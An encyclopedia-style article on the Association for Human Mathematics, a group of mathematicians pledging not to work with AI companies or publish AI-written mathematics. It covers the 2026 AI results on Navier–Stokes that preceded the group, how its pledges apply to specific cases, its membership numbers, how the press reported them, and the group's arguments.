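# The Association for Human Mathematics and Its Pledge on Artificial Intelligence

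## How the association came about

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is a group of research mathematicians that opposes the influence of artificial intelligence (AI) companies on mathematics. Its members publicly promise not to work with commercial AI companies and not to publish mathematical texts written by AI models. They can also promise to keep AI models out of their own research. The AHM went public in September 2026, four days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that its AI agents had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI published several hundred more results in a single day.

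### Mathematical research and AI models before September 2026

Research mathematicians mainly produce proofs, arguments that lead step by step from accepted facts to a new statement and leave no room for exceptions. They write up their proofs as papers, which colleagues referee before a journal accepts them, and a paper that settles a hard problem can establish its author's career. They also train students, who learn largely by working on open problems within their reach.

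Here, an AI model is a system such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that produces text, code or proofs in response to a prompt. A proof from such a model can read well and still contain a false step, so AI companies often supply a second version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step is valid. Mathematicians call this version a formalised proof. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they set out to prove.

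Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) recall in *On mass-produced math* that five years earlier every AI system struggled with simple grade-school word problems. Allison (2026) reports in *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* that RedNote, a Chinese model, got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. Olympiad problems are set for school pupils and have known solutions, but that same month Anthropic's Claude Fable settled an open problem, the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. It disproved the conjecture with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. Howlett observes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier, a result of that importance would have been enough to win a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job.

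The counterexample appeared days before the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest meeting, held every four years. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, said there on 24 July that AI had brought on "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, at the same congress and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI, where he said he would work on safety. The profession had already begun to organise. In June, the International Mathematical Union had endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which asks for common rules.

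Costs were falling too. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results and reported that the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Ordinary users noticed the change in their own work. Miek Messerschmidt, a mathematician in Johannesburg, told Allison that Claude had spent half an hour on a problem that had stumped him. He felt both disconcerted and relieved to be spared a dead end.

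### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had placed it on a list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with $1 million for each, and only one of the seven had fallen before. The equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν Δu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water) and f any external force. The condition on the right means that the fluid does not compress. Viscosity tends to smooth motion out, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether it always does so fast enough to prevent a singularity, or blow-up, in which a fluid that starts out moving smoothly speeds up without bound within a finite time.

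OpenAI's agents proved that a blow-up can happen. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a vortex. The vortex spirals inward, grows long and thin, and shrinks while it speeds up, and its energy stays finite throughout. The difficulty is that the separate terms of the equation become enormous near the vortex, yet they have to cancel so precisely that the force f, which makes up the difference, remains smooth.

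The Clay Institute's official text gives four versions of the problem. Versions A and B state that solutions stay smooth, and versions C and D state that they can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, either of which resolves the problem as the institute posed it. Both versions allow an outside force, so the proof does not cover the case without one.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and on 1 September it began to set groups of agents on every open Millennium problem. (An agent is a running copy of the model that can use tools and, in this case, send messages to other agents.) Nearly 100 agents first proved, in about 50 hours, that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution to build on, and passed useful ideas between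 groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, formalised it in Lean in 17 more hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

### The dispute over unpublished work

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had spent years building singular solutions out of infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution by itself. The combined layers blew up, but the force needed to drive them was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions and still had to be made smooth.

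Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had worked on that step for about a year using several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, they proved on 15 August that the Euler equations can blow up, and had the proof checked in Lean a week later. They delayed publication to turn the model's nearly unreadable argument into a proper paper. Then word of their progress reached OpenAI. Just before midnight on 7 September they released what they had, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI's announcement followed about 12 hours later.

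Scientific American reported that day that OpenAI was accused of taking up the problem after learning that the two men were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this, but said that rumours of solved Millennium problems had prompted its effort, that it later understood the rumours to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that the pair had priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. But Buckmaster had been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

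OpenAI's own account therefore confirms that a rumour about other people's unfinished work started the race. It is harder to judge whether the drafts played any part. The company's best evidence against copying is that the two Euler proofs differ, because Buckmaster and Alpöge used an outside force and OpenAI's agents did not. This evidence is weaker for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's proof does rely on a smooth force, as the Madrid approach would suggest. However, OpenAI had assigned separate groups of agents to the different versions of the problem, so some were bound to try the forced one.

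Mathematicians with no stake in the quarrel also had reason to worry. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the issue as whether researchers could trust the big AI companies' tools with unpublished discoveries. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Tao raised a concern that would remain even if every company handled its users' data impeccably. If a mere rumour can prompt a huge AI effort on a problem before the people working on it have finished, mathematicians have an incentive to stop sharing promising ideas with each other.

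### The founding of the AHM

The AHM introduced itself on 12 September in a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts. Around the same time, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration against the way AI companies pursue mathematics, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

*The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), a short post published by Proofs and Prompts, is signed "AHM communications group", with no personal names. According to the post, mathematicians at all career stages run the organisation collectively, and they founded it mainly to defend their subject and its practitioners "from the jaws of AI companies". The group wants mathematicians to examine critically how they use AI models throughout their work, including research, writing, teaching and mentoring.

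Joining is free, and members take on no duties beyond the public promises. The post invites "anyone", but the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page limits membership to people in the mathematical research community from graduate level upwards. The list of members is public. Those who want to do more can join working groups, and the three central ones deal with teaching, hiring practices and journal policies. These subjects follow from problems the association lists on its home page, where it writes that journals face an "explosion" of submissions with AI as co-author and that students are losing chances to understand the subject deeply. The groups are meant to draft policies and tools that departments, journals and professional societies could adopt. In September the groups were still being set up, so the founding texts report no results.

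The blog received the announcement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI's. The post mentions neither OpenAI nor Navier–Stokes. Its complaints concern the AI industry as a whole, including damage to the environment and to society, and most of them would have applied equally well in July. The Navier–Stokes affair may well have led the founders to act sooner, but the post gives little reason to think it gave rise to the AHM.

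### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written manuscripts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and documents. Press figures for its size differ, mainly because some reporters counted papers and others counted results. The repository held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Constantin (2026) reported these numbers the next day in *OpenAI maths release*, and Leech and colleagues arrived at the same ones. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) refers to the families when it mentions more than 350 findings.

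The manuscripts came from the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts addressed 372 of them, or about 9%. By the count of Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed complete solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

A 6% success rate on problems that had defeated specialists is remarkable, especially at such a low cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this would cost $100 to $1,000. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof a month earlier had needed thousands of agents and several million dollars.

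Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the release's 722 manuscripts, or 22%, as checked by computer using Lean. Leech and colleagues give 42%, but that is a share of the 372 problems, or about 156 of them. The two counts are nearly the same, but the share of problems is more informative because several manuscripts can belong to one problem. More than half of the problems still had no complete formalised proof in the first week. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results "could have issues", and by 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs.

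The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. The 199-page manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none in the strip has a real part below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip's width. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). The proof comes with a Lean version, but it was an exception to the cheap standard procedure, and a person edited the text for readability. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that a human who had done it would have received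 "an instant Fields Medal".

Another manuscript is about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, the question of whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The manuscript is 62 pages long and depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the repository, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. They include a faster way to multiply matrices and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points at distance one always have different colours.

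The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had advised OpenAI on how to publish its results. A week before OpenAI published them, the group had asked AI companies to stop testing hard mathematical problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave an average computing cost and supplied prompts for ten of the results. It kept the model private but said it was working towards a responsible release.

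The AHM's announcement was made public 24 days before OpenAI published this collection of manuscripts, so the association cannot have been an answer to it, although some reports present it as one. The collection's release may still have helped the association grow to the 1,008 members that Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reported for 21 October.

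## What members promise

All 1,008 of those members had made two promises, and 654 of them had made a third as well. The Association for Human Mathematics sets the promises out on its membership page and calls them commitments:

1. Members do not work with commercial AI companies by giving them "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity".
2. Members do not publish mathematical texts "generated by AI models". They publish only "their own writing, as opposed to outputs of AI tools".
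3. Members who choose to join the AI-free caucus also "do not use AI models in a research capacity".

Everyone who joins also agrees to tell their collaborators about the commitments.

These are short rules for messy situations, and a mathematician who is thinking of joining will soon run into cases that they do not settle. Applied to some likely ones, the wording gives these results:

| Case | Members outside the caucus | AI-free caucus |
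|---|---|---|
| Writing benchmark problems for an AI company, paid or unpaid | Barred | Barred |
| Advising an AI company through an independent, unpaid group | Unclear | Unclear |
| Writing a paper with an employee of an AI company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Taking a grant that an AI company funds | Probably allowed, depending on its terms | Probably allowed, depending on its terms |
| Sending OpenAI corrections to its manuscripts | Probably barred | Probably barred |
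| Publishing such corrections independently | Allowed | Allowed |
| Asking a model for a counterexample | Allowed | Barred |
| Asking a model to point out mistakes in one's English | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Publishing paragraphs that a model has rewritten in better English | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publishing a joint paper that contains a co-author's AI-written section | Barred | Barred |
| Publishing a joint paper whose proof a co-author found with AI | Allowed | Unclear |
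| Writing a Lean proof by hand | Allowed | Allowed |
| Having a model write a Lean proof | Allowed, but publishing it is unclear | Probably barred |

The AHM also answers questions in a membership FAQ, and an answer there would take precedence over any reading of the bare wording.

### Dealings with AI companies

A member breaks the first commitment only by working with a company and giving it one of the four things on the list. The membership page does not define any of the four. On a natural reading, technical labour includes writing software or grading a model's proofs, mathematical knowledge includes supplying problems or promising ideas, consultation is advice of any kind, and publicity includes appearing in a company's announcement or providing a quotation for it. The AHM says on its home page that the industry uses mathematics to advertise its products, which is probably why the list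 includes publicity.

The promise covers unpaid work as well as paid work. In its announcement on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the AHM had described the promise as "not to work for AI companies", which sounds like a ban on taking a job. The membership page uses "with" instead of "for", and people often give advice or lend their names without pay. The promise therefore rules out both a salaried post and an unpaid afternoon spent explaining to a company's researchers which open problems are worth trying.

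The commitment clearly bars members from writing benchmark problems for an AI company, because doing so gives the company both labour and knowledge. A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, used to measure how well a model performs. The commitment does not apply if a university commissions the same questions, even though AI companies may well test their models on them.

It is harder to tell which firms count as commercial AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly do. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but a mathematician could work with either on cryptography without working on AI. The pledge's wording does not make clear whether it allows this.

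The pledge also does not settle what members should do about colleagues who work for these companies. Tristan Buckmaster, for example, spent about a year working on fluid equations with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. If the employee joins a project privately, the member is working with a person rather than a company. If the company assigns the employee to the project, provides the computing power and announces the result, the member has given the company knowledge and publicity. Many collaborations will fall somewhere between these two cases.

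Being a company's customer is different from working with it, and the AHM almost certainly doesn't mean the first commitment to forbid members from using commercial models. A member who discusses an unpublished idea with ChatGPT does, in a sense, hand over mathematical knowledge, as Buckmaster may have done when he put his drafts into Codex. But if the first commitment forbade this, every member would already have promised to keep commercial models out of research, and the optional third commitment would add almost nothing.

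The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which advised OpenAI on how to publish its October results, is a test case for what counts as "consultation". Martin Hairer, a professor at EPFL in Lausanne and at Imperial College London, is one of its nine members. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) insists that the group is independent of OpenAI and all other AI labs. He acknowledges that the impetus came from OpenAI, in its response to the statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and that the company contacted some of the nine. But the members receive no money, and nobody else takes part in their conversations. Apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly or whose advice they can seek. Hairer says their overall aim is to represent the interests of mathematicians.

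Whether an AHM member could sit on this group may depend on how the group operates from day to day. Advice to a company is consultation even if it is unpaid, and a company can use its advisers' names as publicity. The AHM made a similar complaint in a text of 7 October on its statements page, Association for Human Mathematics' *Statements* (2026), where it wrote that OpenAI "claimed to derive its legitimacy" from the group. But the AHM also cited the group's call for an end to tests on private models as a point against OpenAI, and did not criticise the mathematicians who had made it. It would be odd to describe a public demand like this as working with the company, but confidential discussions with OpenAI's staff would be much closer to consultation.

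Error reports raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A member who finds a mistake in one of the October manuscripts and reports it to OpenAI gives the company knowledge and free technical work. That looks like a breach, although one could object that a single email does not amount to working with the company. Publishing a correction in a paper or on a blog is safer. Mathematicians routinely correct published work in public, and a member who does so does not become OpenAI's collaborator just because its staff can read the correction. Similarly, a member who tells a journalist that an AI-written proof is brilliant helps the company without working with it.

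In the statement of 7 October, the AHM urged all mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI". Its members had already promised when they joined not to work with any commercial AI company.

Grants are hard to judge because the commitment covers what members give to companies, not what they receive. Actu Alt Plus reports that OpenAI is financing a programme of the Simons Foundation, a private funder of research. A member who accepted money from such a programme would not, just by accepting it, provide any of the four things on the list. The terms of the grant could change this, for example if they required progress reports to the company or an appearance at its events. Even the customary acknowledgement in a paper gives the funder a little publicity. The AHM's home page also commits the association to keeping mathematics independent of corporate interests, and a member who relied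 on OpenAI's money would be working against that purpose even while keeping the promise.

### Who wrote the text

The second commitment covers reviews, referee reports, lecture notes, teaching materials and books as well as papers. A referee report usually goes in confidence to a journal's editor, and lecture notes may be shared only with a class, so "publishing" here seems to mean passing a text on to other people in a professional role. The list is open-ended, so it is unclear whether a grant application or a reference for a student counts as a mathematical text.

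The commitment covers only the writing. Members outside the caucus can ask a model for a counterexample or a complete proof, check the answer, write it up in their own words and publish it without breaking their promise. The membership page does not require them to tell readers that a paper's central idea came from a model, although a journal may.

Many AI users would find the two required commitments acceptable. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using AI models "quite a lot" in his research at Université Paris Cité, and sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. The AHM's rule for ordinary members likewise lets a model find either proof, as long as a person writes it up. Idrissi is also extremely concerned about AI's environmental, economic and political consequences. People who share those concerns and use the tools every day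 can still make both commitments.

The word "generated" is unclear when a person and a model have both worked on the same sentences. If a model lists the mistakes in a mathematician's imperfect English and the mathematician fixes them by hand, the result is plainly the mathematician's own writing. If the model returns a polished version and the mathematician pastes it in, the text is both the mathematician's own writing and the output of an AI tool, which the AHM treats as opposites. A machine translation is even harder to classify, because the mathematician chose none of its words. The AHM's statement that mathematical writing "should have human authorship" supports permitting translation, since a human composed the original, but the phrase about outputs weighs against it. This is probably the most important gap in the commitments for mathematicians who do not write easily in English.

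Terence Tao reposted the AHM's statement of 7 October, Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), on his blog with a note that AI had converted it from another file format. Strictly speaking, the version on his blog was the output of an AI tool, although people had chosen the words. The second commitment did not apply, because a political statement is not a mathematical text. However, an author could convert a paper in the same way, and it would be unreasonable to call that paper AI-generated. A sensible test might therefore be whether the model chose the words. This would permit conversion and spelling corrections and exclude a model's first draft, but rewriting and translation would remain in dispute.

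In a joint paper, every author publishes the whole text, so a member cannot put their name to it if a co-author's AI-written introduction remains, even if the member wrote every other page. If the co-author used a model only to find the argument and people did all the writing, the member has not broken the second commitment.

Lean is not an AI model, and none of the commitments mentions it. A member who writes Lean code by hand and runs the checker breaks no promise. Many people now have a model write the code, though. A formalised proof states and proves a theorem, like a paper, but it exists mainly for a computer to check, and the AHM's list does not include formalised proofs. A member who published their own paper with an AI-written Lean file could argue that the file is software, but a stricter colleague could answer that members have promised to publish only their own writing.

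### Research without AI models

The third commitment covers work done before writing begins. Members of the AI-free caucus promise to carry out "core mathematical activities" without prompting AI tools. The AHM's three examples are finding proofs, exploring examples and posing research questions. Members therefore may not ask an AI tool for a counterexample, because that would be both exploring examples and trying to prove a conjecture false.

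Idrissi asks models to try to prove things, suggest approaches and find counterexamples. A caucus member could not use models for any of these. When one model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others what is wrong with it before reading it critically himself. The pledge probably rules out this use of models too. The three activities the AHM names don't include checking proofs, but they are only examples, and it is hard to see how a mathematician could test a new proof other than in a research capacity.

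He also asks models to look for references, explain unfamiliar mathematics and write code. The wording is ambiguous about these uses. A literature search is part of research, so the ban on using models "in a research capacity" seems to cover it. But it is not obviously a core mathematical activity, and the September announcement asked caucus members to abstain from AI only in core activities. Whether code is covered depends on its purpose. A program that computes ten thousand cases of a conjecture explores examples, but one that tidies a bibliography does not. A strict caucus member would avoid all of these uses, but one who relied on the narrower wording about core activities could reasonably defend them.

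Because the promise is about prompting, it does not stop a caucus member from reading what other people's models have produced. A number theorist in the caucus could study the October proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, cite it and build on it without prompting a model. Refusing to rely on any AI-found results would be very hard, because as such results enter the literature, a mathematician would have to trace the origin of every theorem they used.

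The promise is harder to apply when a co-author uses AI. A caucus member who asks a co-author to put a question to a model is obviously evading the promise. If the co-author brings a proof that a model suggested, the member has not used an AI model, but their joint paper is no longer the result of research done without AI. The wording concerns the member's own conduct, so it probably permits this, though some members will feel that this defeats the point of the promise.

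The caucus promise is also limited to research, so a caucus member may ask a model how to organise a course on algebra. But the second commitment still applies to the lecture notes, so the member has to write them.

### Collaborators, checks and penalties

Members are supposed to tell their collaborators about the commitments. The AHM does not specify when, but telling them is most useful at the start of a project, when a co-author who likes to draft with AI can still agree to write without it or decline to take part. Only the member is bound by the commitments, so collaborators remain free to use AI in their other work and to take a job at OpenAI.

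The membership page describes no procedure for checking that members keep their promises and no penalty for breaking them, and it does not mention expulsion. Nobody outside the association has to act on a broken promise either. As Actu Alt Plus points out, membership is a public signature and not a rule of a journal or a university, so an editor has no duty to reject a member's AI-written paper for breaking the pledge.

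Only reputation is left to hold members to their promises. The AHM publishes its members' names and marks those in the caucus with a small square, so colleagues can compare a member's promises with what they see the member doing. A job at an AI company or an appearance in its advertising is usually public knowledge. Colleagues may suspect that AI wrote a paper, but the author can deny it. They cannot see a private conversation with a model, so the most demanding of the three commitments is also the one that depends most on members' honesty.

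### How many have promised what

On 8 October 2026, the Association for Human Mathematics listed 808 members, 532 of whom (66%) belonged to the AI-free caucus. By 21 October, according to Actu Alt Plus, it had 1,008 members, 654 of whom (65%) were in the caucus. The other 354 had made only the two required commitments.

If everyone in the caucus keeps their word, at most 354 members of the association use AI in research. The true number is probably lower, since some of the 354 may never use a model but prefer not to promise that publicly, or may want to keep the option open.

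Between the two dates the membership grew by 200 and the caucus by 122. If no existing member changed status and nobody left, 61% of the newcomers joined the caucus, slightly less than the share among earlier members. Growth slowed from about 31 members a day in the AHM's first 26 days to about 15 a day in the next 13. These rates are rough because the association updates its list only about once a week.

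The AHM gives totals for the membership and for the caucus, but does not break them down by country or career stage. Visitors to the page can sort the list by date of joining, first name or last name.

### What the press reported

The numbers caused confusion in October, after the membership passed a thousand. The French technology site Developpez.com ran an article headlined *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA dans leurs recherches* ("More than a thousand mathematicians pledge not to use AI in their research"). 快科技's *全球千名顶尖数学家联手抵制人工智能* (2026; roughly, "A thousand top mathematicians worldwide unite to boycott AI"), a Chinese report of 23 October, also claims that more than a thousand mathematicians have promised not to use AI models in their own research, and not to work for any AI company.

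Both reports are right that the association had more than a thousand members and that these members had promised not to work for AI companies. But only 654 had promised to keep AI models out of their research, so the headline figure is too high by more than half. The Chinese report also presents this optional commitment as one every member had made, and it omits the required commitment on published texts.

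The Chinese headline also calls the members "top" mathematicians, although the article notes that they include doctoral students as well as professors. Members have promised only not to provide knowledge by working with an AI company, which is much narrower than the headline's claim that they will not let AI companies harvest their knowledge. They still publish papers, and the commitments cannot stop a company from training a model on those papers.

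The two reports probably share a source. 快科技 credits unnamed foreign media, and both outlets mistakenly call the AHM an association of "human mathematicians" rather than of human mathematics. The error changes the meaning slightly, since the AHM is defending a way of doing mathematics and most of its critics are human mathematicians too.

Actu Alt Plus was more accurate. Its article of 22 October opens with the promise about published texts, which all 1,008 members had made, and gives the caucus figure separately. Its main slip is describing the association as open to everyone, when membership is limited to the research community.

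The membership figures, like the founding date, are evidence against the French summary on Developpez.com, which also presents the revolt as a consequence of OpenAI's October release. The AHM already listed 808 members on 8 October, two days after the release, which is 80% of its 21 October total. Since the association updates its list only weekly, many of those 808, and perhaps nearly all, had joined before OpenAI published any of the manuscripts.

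## The case for refusing

The AHM explains its pledge in four short paragraphs on its home page and a few lines on its membership page. Between them they contain five arguments, and a mathematician can accept any one of these while rejecting the rest. Someone who thinks the AI industry does more good than harm may still believe that mathematicians should write their own papers. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may see nothing wrong with asking a model for a counterexample. None of the arguments supports all three commitments equally well:

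| Argument | Commitment it supports best | What it gives no reason for |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics aims at human understanding | Publishing only one's own writing | Turning down work with an AI company |
| Doing mathematics is rewarding in itself | Research without AI models | Objecting to other people's use of AI |
| Helping AI companies costs mathematics its independence | No work with AI companies | Avoiding an openly available model run on a university's machines |
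| Working with AI companies makes one complicit in harm | No work with AI companies | Rejecting a text just because a model wrote it |
| Students lose their training and prospects | Own writing and AI-free research, for those still learning | Abstention by established researchers |

The association's public list gives members' names but not their reasons. Press reports describe some members' reasons without naming them. Several mathematicians have made similar arguments under their own names, on blogs or in support of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They are not necessarily members, and some of them wrote before the association existed.

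### Mathematics as human understanding

The Association for Human Mathematics writes on its home page, "Mathematical progress requires human expertise, cultivated through writing and careful thinking." It concludes that automating the production and consumption of mathematics undermines the foundations of the field.

The argument starts from the view that a proof is valuable mainly because it shows people why something is true, so a correct proof that nobody understands is worth much less than it seems. This view is older than the AHM. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with a line from Bill Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, says that the theorem he considers his second best takes only a few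 pages to prove once the preliminaries are in place, and that the preliminaries are even easier. He clearly doesn't rank his theorems by how hard they were to prove, which is roughly how the press ranks the achievements of AI models.

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, relied on the same premise in June 2026, when he endorsed the Leiden Declaration. He wrote that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics", and concluded that the subject can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians, whose communal spirit he thought it crucial to preserve. This adds to Thurston's line the idea that people sustain understanding together. If Scholze is right, one reader who learns a great deal from a model's proof does not replace a seminar of people who can explain it to each other. But he wrote three months before the AHM was founded, in support of a declaration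 that asks for common rules, so he was not endorsing the AHM's pledge.

The AHM's argument also depends on the premise that understanding grows through writing and hard thought. Writing out a proof often reveals that a step that seemed clear is not, and an author who lets a model write the explanation can miss this. Some of the unnamed members whose reasons 快科技 reported shared this worry, saying they would never publish a result they could not fully understand and confirm for themselves.

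These two premises fit the commitment on published texts very well, since a member outside the caucus may take a proof from a model but must understand it well enough to write it up. They support AI-free research less firmly. A mathematician who asks a model for a counterexample may miss what a week of failed attempts would have taught, or may spend the saved week on a harder question and learn more. To justify giving up AI models altogether, the AHM would have to show that the mathematician usually learns less.

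The argument is stronger because it does not depend on AI models making mistakes. A formalised proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. Nicholas Williams made this point in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses to the October release. He accepted that mathematicians had learned many new facts from it, but insisted that the end goal "must always be human understanding". He added that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

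The argument gives no reason to avoid working for AI companies, since a mathematician could grade proofs for OpenAI every Friday and still write every word of their own papers. But it does apply to a use of AI that the pledge allows. Although the AHM objects to the automated consumption of mathematics as well as its production, members outside the caucus can have a model summarise every new paper instead of reading any themselves. If careful thinking builds expertise, this habit could do more damage than having a model write a paper's introduction.

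### The reward of doing it oneself

The Association for Human Mathematics affirms "the inherent value of human mathematics" by offering members the choice of AI-free research. Its membership page does not explain the phrase, but the members in 快科技's report describe mathematics as a craft that takes years to refine, and the satisfaction of reaching a result as an essential part of research. They do not want to switch off their own thinking and hand their work to a machine. According to the headline of *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, the pledge's two aims are the future of academic careers and the preservation of mathematics as a rewarding human activity.

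A signatory of the Leiden Declaration writes in a comment on its website that a mathematician who comes across an interesting thought, works towards a satisfying conclusion and presents it elegantly is doing the same thing as any other artist. The comparison shows why speed doesn't matter here, since someone who enjoys painting gains nothing from a machine that finishes the picture sooner.

Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, describes the pleasure more exactly in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026). Sadhukhan enjoys discovering an idea even if others already know it, and feels "an additional happiness" when it seems to be new. Anyone can keep the first pleasure by not using AI, however good the models become. The second depends on finding the idea before anyone else, so refusing to use AI oneself cannot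 protect it if a company's agents are working on the same problems. Williams may have had this loss in mind when he wrote that the end of an era of human problem-solving "feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems".

Of the five arguments, this one supports AI-free research most directly, because the reward comes from finding proofs and exploring examples, the activities the caucus reserves for people. It supports the commitment on published texts only for mathematicians who enjoy writing, and many do not. It is irrelevant to company work, since a consultant can enjoy doing mathematics as much as anyone.

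The reason is also personal, since a mathematician can find delegation joyless without thinking that a colleague who delegates is doing anything wrong. Sadhukhan has used substantial AI assistance in a few papers and noticed the difference in the experience, but hasn't concluded that everyone should stop. The essay carries a note that ChatGPT helped to organise, draft and refine it. An AHM member could have published it with that help only because it is an essay about mathematics and not a mathematical text.

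### Independence from AI companies

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) begins its case against working with AI companies by arguing that the industry has chosen mathematics to advertise its products, "regardless of the consequences to our discipline". A famous open problem suits this purpose because everyone can grasp that specialists had failed for 90 years, even though hardly anyone can follow the proof. Companies benefit from having mathematicians help with this advertising by choosing promising problems, checking the answers and telling reporters why they matter.

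On this argument, the risk is that the company's idea of progress then displaces the mathematicians' own. Michael Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, warned in June that industry publicity, which the mass media often repeat uncritically, promotes "a distorted image of the purposes and priorities of mathematics". Harris is a professor at Columbia University and helped write the Leiden Declaration. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a press release about the declaration from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), describes how mathematicians could lose control of their research agenda if commercial interests, or simply what the technology can do, determine which questions people work on.

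Henry Wilton gave a concrete version of the argument in the collection that Proofs and Prompts published after the October release. He described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries. The problems give a field its structure, its long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and they are valuable because mathematicians have agreed to value them. OpenAI used up several hundred of them in one day. Wilton did not dispute that AI would have disrupted the field anyway, but he thought that releasing everything at once left no time to prepare.

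He also objected that OpenAI named no authors, did not submit the papers to journals, and had not shared basic information about how it selected problems or how often the model failed. (The figure of about 4,000 attempted problems does give a rough overall failure rate, but it doesn't show what made the solved ones easier.) His last complaint was that the models learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had made freely available, and that the companies now own the valuable product.

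The AHM responded on 7 October, the day after the release, with a statement that combined the arguments about understanding and independence. It began by noting that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over plagiarism, copyright infringement and trademark dilution, and then said that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". It accused the company of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research" for ignoring the advisory group AGMAI's central request, which was to end tests on private models. It rejected OpenAI's view that the release advanced mathematics, and called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. It ended by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding.

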